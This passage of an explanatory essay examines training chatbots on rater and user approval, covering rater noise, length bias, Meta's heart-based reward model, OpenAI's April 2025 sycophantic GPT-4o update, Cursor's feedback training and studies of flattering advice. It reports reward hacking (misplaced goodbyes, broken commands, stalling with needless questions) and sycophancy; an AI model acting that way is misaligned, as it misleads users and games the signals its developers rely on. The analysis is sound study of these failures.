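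A flipped label shows that the choice of raters matters, but not which label is right. The ratio also treats any spread within a theme as inconsistency, even though prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in seriousness. A rater who scores every privacy prompt 90 would look more consistent than one who gives the question about recording grades a 30 and the one about pupils' personal details a 70, though the second rater has read the prompts more carefully. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove careful raters, and it would probably remove lenient ones whose views are sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

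The harm scores also aren't mostly random. *PluriHarms* reports that methods tailored to individual raters predicted harm scores significantly better than methods based on the consensus. Tailoring wouldn't help if people answered at random. Some of the gain might come from habits, such as always scoring high, but a stable habit still differs from a non-attitude.

### Does the noise average out?

A defender of RLHF can accept that many raters have no opinion and reply that their guesses cancel out. Suppose that 40% of raters guess at random between answers A and B, and that 70% of the others prefer A. The share choosing A is

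0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%,

so A still wins. The guessing does have a cost. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in reward is log(62/38), or about 0.49, when it would have been 0.85 without the guessers. Small panels will also make mistakes, and a majority of five such raters would pick B about 28% of the time. More raters would solve that problem.

Now suppose that B is longer, and that people with no opinion usually take the longer answer, choosing A only 10% of the time. The share choosing A becomes

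0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%.

B now wins, although most people with an opinion prefer A. Adding raters makes the result worse, because a majority of five would still pick A about 43% of the time, but a majority of a thousand almost never would. With these numbers, B wins whenever the guessers choose A less than 20% of the time.

A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons across prompts, so random guesses about particular answers tend to cancel out. But if length influences raters' guesses on every topic, the reward model will learn that pattern.

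PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error. Two prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one by asking what a security researcher would do and the other on behalf of someone studying penetration testing. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't close that gap, because the change in wording shifted scores in the same direction on average.

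### What raters reward

Lambert lists biases that can pass from raters into models. Raters give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and they favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with the user. He considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy.

The PRISM follow-up gives some idea of how strong these effects are. Among the first answers participants saw, the odds that an answer would be chosen were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen about 61% of the time. This is a correlation, and a longer answer may contain more useful information, especially when the answers are only 50 or 60 words long.

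Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model grade the answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. Raters liked flattery, but they liked concrete, relevant content about twice as much. Among answers of equal length, each extra point for specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for behaving like a friend.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. The closest trait the study measured was taking a clear position instead of hedging, which had no detectable effect on ratings and a small effect on rankings. An answer can hedge about politics and still sound certain about a fact, so this doesn't show whether a confident tone misleads raters. An answer's place on the screen made little difference, as participants' favourites appeared in each of the four places between 23% and 29% of the time.

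The same study provides the best evidence that raters' answers carry real information. Two of its four models were trained on PRISM's ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and the other with an adjustment for each participant. When participants saw one answer from each model, they chose the individually adjusted model 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and a model given only a written description of the participant 17.7%. They made these choices two years after the ratings, without knowing which model had written which answer. If the ratings had been mostly noise, participants would be unlikely to have preferred the two models trained on them.

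Length explains part of that success. When Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, they told the models to keep answers under 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings. The models trained on those ratings still gave first answers about 71 characters longer than the others. After the researchers controlled for length, the individually adjusted model kept a clear lead over the original, but the lead of the model trained on everyone's ratings shrank much more. The raters had passed on both a real preference and a taste for longer answers.

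### Would a better model of errors be enough?

Engineers could try to separate the two statistically. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this, provided that the model of raters' errors includes systematic ones. The simplest version takes the earlier formula with a pull, b, and makes the pull depend on the difference in length:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + c(L_A − L_B)),

where L is an answer's length in hundreds of characters and c is the strength of the pull. Odds of 1.57 for every 100 characters would put c at about 0.45. The developer could estimate c from the data and then train the chatbot on r alone, so that padding an answer would no longer earn it anything.

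This works if length and quality vary separately. But a candid answer about the café may be longer because it mentions the rent, and then the formula would put part of what raters valued into c, which the developer discards. To separate length from quality, researchers could pad an answer without adding content and measure how many more raters choose it. Even then, treating a feature's influence on raters as an error is a normative assumption, which is easy to accept for padding but harder for warmth.

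Developers could also estimate how many raters are guessing by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 job. In the example above, assume that everyone with an opinion gives the same answer twice. If the other 40% of raters guessed at random, they would repeat their answers half the time. Overall agreement would be 80%, and a developer could correctly infer that 40% were guessing. If they followed length instead, they would repeat their answers 82% of the time, raising overall agreement to about 93%. A developer who assumed that guesses were random would then conclude that only about 14% of raters were guessing, even though the guessers had changed the winner in this dataset.

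## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

Users' reactions might be better evidence than raters' comparisons, partly because users don't have to react. A rater has to choose an answer even if she doesn't care which is better, but a user who gives a chatbot's message a heart probably liked something about it. Han and colleagues, who built the reward model that predicts "Love" reactions on Meta's chatbot, argue that the guidelines researchers write for raters may miss real users' goals, circumstances and values. They therefore proposed *reinforcement learning from user feedback*, which rewards a model for answers that users are likely to mark as good.

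The argument is convincing for individual requests, because the café owner knows whether she came for encouragement or a check of her budget, while a rater has to guess. But it doesn't show that hearts represent users in general, since only about one message in a thousand gets one and the researchers labelled the rest negative.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice often begins with "vibes". To check theirs, they used the positive link between hearts and retention in a user's second week, adjusting for factors such as how many messages each person had sent on the first day. A ten-point rise in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds of staying.

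When the share of messages given hearts was ten points higher, the odds that a user came back were 8% higher. This difference is small: if half of a group would have come back anyway, it raises that to about 52%. Ten points is also a very large increase when the average is 0.1%, since a user would have to give hearts to one more message in every ten. People who already like the app are probably more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so the hearts may not cause them to return.

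Another difficulty is that a user normally sees one answer, whereas a rater compares two. The researchers tested how much this matters on a public set of paired answers from Anthropic. They threw away one answer from each pair at random and gave the other a label of 1 if raters had chosen it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on whole pairs. However, raters had judged every answer in that set, whereas most of the zeros in Meta's logs belong to answers that nobody judged. The experiment is therefore better evidence for learning from single judgments than for learning from missing feedback.

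### Three versions of one chatbot

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot, all starting from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so training balanced the three aims overall rather than within each answer.

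In a live test, the company randomly assigned each user to one of the versions and counted the hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate sets of prompts, with no users involved.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
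| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. We don't know what the users who received the other 998,720 replies thought of the change. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave several hearts.

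The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward-model score are hard to interpret, because adding 10 to every score would change the percentages but none of the model's predictions. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that a rater would prefer a typical answer from the original version about 52% of the time against the first heart-trained version and 56% against the second. The second loss is real, but smaller than a reader might infer from "16%".

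Users would have noticed the change in tone most. Han and colleagues found the heart-trained versions more cheerful and fonder of exclamation marks, with answers about as long as before. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also received the most hearts in the training data. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. A chatbot trained this way would respond more warmly to the café plan but would be no more likely to mention the rent.

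### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The rise in "bye" is an example of *reward hacking*, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to track. Users often send a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message in the training data. The reward model learned this association, and training then made goodbyes more common.

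Some of the goodbyes came at odd moments. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greets the chatbot, and it says hello and then that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish, and the version with the greatest weight on hearts says goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Suppose users give a heart to the last message of a good conversation, whatever that message says. Chatbots tend to say goodbye in last messages, so goodbyes and hearts will occur together even if the goodbyes don't cause the hearts. Moving the goodbye to the start of the conversation then wouldn't earn more hearts. The reward model's input included up to ten earlier turns, which in principle should have helped it recognise a misplaced goodbye, but it evidently didn't learn to do this well enough.

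Goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase. Their share of all replies rose by about two percentage points. Even if each extra goodbye had been twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, the total would have risen by only about 2%. The cheerful tone is the obvious candidate for the rest.

This makes the result harder to judge. Anyone who reads the transcripts can see that a goodbye is out of place after "hello". But cheerfulness might be a trick that attracts hearts, or it might be what those users wanted, and no one can tell which from the hearts alone.

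### What the reward model could predict

Meta's case for using predicted hearts as a release test rests on the correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. This is strong evidence that the reward model can rank versions by how many hearts they will get, but with only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation is also based on averages over 10,000 prompts, and the reward model is less accurate for individual messages. Given one message that received a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher 85% of the time.

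Training a chatbot for hearts could have weakened the link between predicted and actual hearts. For the two versions the researchers trained this way, the reward model's average prediction rose by 18% and 33%, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the live test's margins of error. So the reward model may have kept predicting hearts quite well even as the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who had just arrived. The correlation compares only predicted and actual hearts, so it cannot show whether those people were better off. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model would overweight positive tone if a company used it alone, and that slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict.

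### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a much larger audience. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users even when doing so was inaccurate or against their interests. OpenAI wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

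By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

A few days later, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several training changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

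Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make a chatbot flatter its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a candid answer to the café plan 1 point above a flattering one, and that three separate changes each add 0.4 to the flattering answer's score. An engineer who tests any one change alone finds the candid answer still ahead by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. If the developer optimises hard enough, even a lead that small can make the model give the flattering answer nearly every time.

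It is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, writing that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's engineers are best placed to know, but neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs data.

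### Why the launch tests didn't stop it

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy specifically, so the company had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It relied on the results and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

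Thumbs ratings were part of the reward, and OpenAI's A/B tests also measure them. If users tend to approve of flattery, the test would therefore have recorded the extra flattery as an improvement.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, some of them anonymously. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had also become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, and one that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but the company released it anyway.

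According to the reporters, OpenAI used return visits to help decide which version to launch. They don't describe return visits as a reward in training, and OpenAI's post mentions only "usage patterns" among the things it tests. A spokesperson told them that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That may often be true, but HH also brought people back.

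People liked the model in the test, but users complained within days of its release. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been an atypical minority while most users went on enjoying the flattery. Flattery may also have pleased people at first and then become tiresome. OpenAI's account gives no figures that would settle this.

OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and the company wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. It didn't justify the rollback by counting votes. OpenAI made a normative assumption when it decided that flattery was a fault whether or not users had approved of it, and it would also have made one by keeping the model.

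The testers deserve some credit, though hindsight makes their warning look clearer than it was. Several were concerned mainly about tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The testers did have one advantage over the people in the A/B test, because they were checking the model against a written standard and not just reporting whether they liked it. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good, and to try some updates on volunteers first.

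### The pull of returning users

Irvine and colleagues showed the commercial appeal of this approach in 2023. Using a reward model to choose replies lengthened conversations on Chai's app by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. They measured retention as an outcome and did not train the reward model on it.

After OpenAI's rollback, what kept users coming back still conflicted with what the company thought was good for them. The restored version dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included it among the updates he called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. That October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff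 that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the *Wall Street Journal* story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The reporters took this to mean training more heavily on users' feedback, including one-click ratings. They wrote that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the higher engagement. "Better use" could also mean more careful use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo from its own source but reported that Altman hadn't said exactly which fixes should come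 first.

The *Journal* story also described how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o. In excerpts from *Sam Altman's Sprint* that a reader posted online, people involved say the training drew on comparisons between two answers, which ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some employees warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

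OpenAI has since reported that, by its own measure, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a *Journal* article of October 2026. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. These findings are about the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether OpenAI has changed how, or how much, it trains on user signals.

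When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them were deeply attached to it and disliked the newer model's guardrails. They still preferred it after several alternatives had become available, so their preference was hardly a passing impulse. But persistence meets only one of the three tests for a genuine preference. The test about illegitimate influence is the difficult one to meet for people whose attachment grew out of the model's flattery.

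### Can other rewards keep approval in check?

In its account of the failed update, OpenAI still defended thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A user whose code crashes, or who finds that a chatbot has invented a reference, may catch a fault that a rater would miss. She might also press thumbs-down because a correct answer annoyed her, but her rating gives the developer a reason to read the conversation and find out. The café owner's thumbs-up gives nobody a reason to look for the missing rent. It is therefore safer for a developer to use disapproval to find faults than to use approval to choose a personality.

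The Meta study also offers some support for balancing approval against other rewards. Han and colleagues found that hearts generally rose with helpfulness but traded off against safety. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the chatbot received more of them with little loss of helpfulness and didn't repeat its goodbyes, so the researchers recorded no visible reward hacking. Yet its use of "bye" almost tripled and it asked half as many follow-up questions as the original, so the lower weight seems to have produced a milder form of the same behaviour.

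They suggest a stricter rule for future training, which would count hearts only if an answer also scored well on helpfulness. When a developer adds weighted rewards together, a large enough gain in hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. It might allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but reject one at the beginning. The rule would work only as well as the helpfulness model, though, and a model that didn't account for the rent would let a flattering answer through.

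Developers differ on how far to rely on users. Nie and colleagues, at Meta, kept trained raters as their main source of reward. Cursor, which makes coding software, instead turns customers' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Coding suits this approach because programmers often find out quickly whether an edit works. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's results, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

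Cursor still encountered reward hacking. Its model began to issue broken commands to other software, which let it avoid negative rewards. It also began to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, presumably because a programmer can't reject an edit that the model hasn't made. Training had the opposite effect on Meta's chatbot, which asked fewer questions because hearts tended to come at the end of a conversation.

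## Do users still endorse the answers they approved?

Cursor's customers often find out quickly whether an edit works, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel or a business plan may rate the answer months before learning whether the advice was good. To learn whether people stand by their ratings, a researcher would ideally ask them to rate the same answers again once they know how things turned out. A company's logs rarely contain that second rating, but in some logged conversations users come back and report what happened.

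### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to check each conversation for three risks. The chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are plotting against her. It might replace her moral judgement with its own, for example by telling her whether she is a good person. It might also take over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a man she is dating. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

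Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations in general. This held across subjects.

Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, and it appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. A developer that checked its ratings mainly on programming questions would hardly notice the problem.

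Sometimes a transcript shows that the user believed the chatbot or acted on its words. Among rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those in which they had adopted false beliefs, but far below-average approval to those in which they had acted, or judged someone, in ways that didn't fit their own values. In the December sample, some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them, and most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they immediately regretted it or that "it wasn't me".

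This contrast suggests that people's ratings depend on what they have noticed. A user who sends a message and sees it backfire knows that something went wrong, but a user who now believes the police are watching him thinks the chatbot helped him, and would probably approve of the conversation again a month later. So a second rating doesn't help much unless the person has learned something in the meantime.

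But the contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified these cases. They recognised actions that didn't fit a user's values largely by expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret about following the chatbot's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Similarly, they treated grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as one sign that a user had adopted a false belief. The ratings therefore can't show how often people regret advice they approved.

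Changed ratings could also miss most of the regret. Suppose 100 people give a thumbs-up to a conversation in which a chatbot wrote their break-up message, and 30 later wish they hadn't sent it. If only 3 of them change their rating, the log will show 97% approval even though 30% of the senders regret the message.

Sharma and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The people who leave ratings are not a random sample of users. A rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated an answer without the risk. Despite these limits, they conclude only that if users had found such behaviour obvious and unpleasant, their ratings should have shown it.

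### Would a reward model favour these answers?

If developers trained on such ratings, the risks might grow. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks did rise during the year, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot.

The researchers therefore tested a reward model directly. One version of Claude wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with an opening for a disempowering answer, such as a request to confirm a doubtful claim or make a decision for the user. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce such an answer. Another version of Claude wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best from samples of different sizes. Choosing from a larger sample optimises harder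 for the reward model's scores.

Suppose 40% of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, and a reward model selects one answer from a sample of four. If it always ranked disempowering answers lowest, it would select one only when all four were disempowering, which happens 0.4⁴, or about 3%, of the time. If it always ranked them highest, it would select one whenever the sample contained any, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time. If its rankings were unrelated to disempowerment, it would select one 40% of the time, whatever the sample size.

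The real reward model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that choosing from more answers did not clearly change the rate of disempowering ones. This is a better result than the thumbs data might suggest, but it also means that a reward model trained partly for honesty did little to prevent disempowering answers on these prompts.

The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was unreliable. It sometimes labeled seemingly equivalent answers differently, and sometimes its label depended on whether the chatbot had added a phrase like "but you know best". Its standard is also debatable, because some people who ask a direct question would reasonably prefer a direct reply. When a user asked for a moral verdict, the grader counted a direct reply as disempowering, but not a refusal or a question about her own values.

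### Advice that takes the user's side

Sharma and colleagues could only observe what users did. Across three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned a total of 2,405 people in the United States to receive advice that either supported or criticised them (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a supportive reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their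 own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

The table shows the estimated difference that supportive advice made, compared with critical advice, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
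| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the supportive advice more highly and were more inclined to seek advice there again, but it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received supportive advice. The quality ratings differed by less than a point, but hard optimisation can magnify even a small difference.

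Participants often didn't seem to realise that the chatbot was flattering them. Many described the supportive one as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier preprint of the research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants made such remarks about as often for the supportive chatbot as for the critical one. The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Someone who wanted an impartial opinion may therefore have approved the advice because she thought it was impartial. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its influence on them.

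The live chat is harder to interpret than the imagined disputes, because nobody had established who was in the wrong. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The second chatbot might therefore have kept blaming a user who had done nothing wrong. She would have been right to give it a low rating and to see no need to apologise.

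None of the experiments included neutral advice, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of each difference came from support raising people's confidence and how much came from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues collected the ratings right after the advice and, in the live study, before telling participants that they had chosen the chatbot's stance in advance. The experiments show that people approve of advice that can make them less willing to repair a relationship, but not whether they would still approve of it a week later.

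### Liking it less and wanting it more

To find out whether approval lasts, researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They wanted to know whether *liking*, the pleasure people get from an experience, would diverge from *wanting*, the desire to seek it out or continue it. Research on addiction uses this distinction because people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

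The researchers varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have lived through things and shows an interest in the user. To control this precisely, they found a direction, v, in the model's internal numerical representations that corresponds to such behaviour, and added it with a chosen strength:

h_new = h + λv,

where h is the model's usual representation. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. Positive values make it warmer, and negative ones make it colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five values between −1 and 1.

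After every chat, participants rated how engaging the AI was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. They then lost 0.17 points per session while the colder versions gained 0.19, so the gap narrowed by about 0.36 points each time. By the twentieth session it was down to

11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4 points.

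A rater who compares two answers in one sitting is like these participants on their first day, when the warm version had its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The participants never reversed their judgement, however, and still found the warmer versions more engaging after a month. Their helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were almost the same for both kinds of AI, and that comparison stayed stable throughout.

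Wanting, by contrast, increased. The main measure, how sad participants felt each week when the conversations ended, rose by about 2 points a week across all versions and faster for the warmer ones, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. After the month, participants with relationship-seeking versions also wanted future AI companionship more, by about 6 points out of 100. Among another 1,506 people who had only one chat, the AI's warmth made no clear difference to how much they wanted such companionship a month later.

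Users felt less understood as the month went on, and this feeling declined faster with the warmer versions. Friends can also grow more attached after the novelty has worn off, which isn't considered a disorder, but in good friendships people usually come to feel better understood as well.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
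|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

The 23% in the last row is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of people would fall into each row if liking and wanting both drifted up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed this pattern, or roughly 25% of people in the first group and 21% in the second. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, the estimate was one extra person in every 11.

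Participants used the AI on a schedule set by the study, so it couldn't test whether they would have chosen to use the warmer AI more often. At the end, they could choose to take the time to say goodbye to the AI. Overall, 44% did, and they reported more sadness about the ending than those who didn't. But the relationship-seeking versions as a group didn't receive significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones.

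The warmer versions lifted people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. After a month, the chats had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health or social connections, which makes their growing attachment harder to defend. A developer that counted return visits might see that users wanted to come back and assume they were benefiting.

### Rating an answer after seeing what it leads to

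Waiting a month for every rating would make training very slow. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a quicker alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. After the model gives advice, a simulation shows the rater what might happen to someone who follows it. The rater then scores the advice, and training rewards advice that still looks good.

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose the flattering answer to the café plan, which put its score about 1 ahead. Suppose the same raters then see a simulated first year for each answer. The woman runs out of money when the rent is due after getting the flattering answer, but finds cheaper premises after getting the candid one. If only 30 raters now choose the flattering answer, its score relative to the candid one becomes log(30/70), or about −0.85. The raters' values haven't changed, but the two sets of ratings would train a model in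 opposite directions.

The researchers tested the method in simulations of three tasks in which an AI acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Users did significantly better with this method than with training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. The researchers found some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. This suggests that developers can sometimes train an AI that both satisfies users and helps them.

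The simulation has to include whatever the rater would otherwise miss. If a model's advice leaves out the rent, its simulation of the café's first year may leave it out too, in which case the rater will approve the flattery with even more confidence. The researchers acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of consequences. Whether a customer buys the right product is probably easier to simulate than how an apology will affect a friendship.

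### Why should the later judgement win?

A later judgement is still a judgement from one point in time, and it can be wrong too. One reason is that good advice sometimes turns out badly. Suppose a café has a 70% chance of bringing its owner a benefit of 10 and a 30% chance of costing her 5. On average it is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5,

while keeping her job is worth a certain 3. If 100 people follow the advice to open a café, about 30 will regret it. If 100 people follow the advice to keep their jobs, perhaps none will, because they never see the cafés that would have succeeded. Thumbs given in hindsight would then favour the cautious advice by 100% to 70%, even though the bolder advice is better on average. Developers could reduce this bias by averaging over many possible outcomes and recording how good or bad each one was, but a single regretful rating can't separate bad advice from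 bad luck.

People's moods and priorities also change. A man might ask a chatbot in the middle of the night whether he visited his mother enough before she died, and give it a thumbs-up when it comforts him. A year later, he might find the exchange embarrassing and wish the chatbot had been more honest about how seldom he went. His later judgement isn't better informed, because he already knew how often he had visited when he gave the thumbs-up. As with the café owner's choices at night and in the morning, we can't tell from the two judgements alone which should count.

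He may simply have wanted comfort, and it is hard to see why that preference should count for less than a wish for candour. People also have good reasons to let someone else decide. Someone who hates writing to his landlord may be glad, now and in ten years, that a chatbot does it for him. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring isn't a problem in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes hand over authority willingly. They consider it disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. They also acknowledge that the high ratings they found may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

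A later judgement deserves more weight when the person has learned something she would have wanted to know at the time, not just because it is later. If the café owner would have withdrawn her thumbs-up had someone mentioned the rent, her first approval is weak evidence of what she wanted, whether or not the café succeeds. The same is true of someone who approved advice about a quarrel because she mistakenly thought it was impartial. But if she knew the chatbot would take her side and wanted an ally for the evening, later regret is a much weaker reason to discount her approval.

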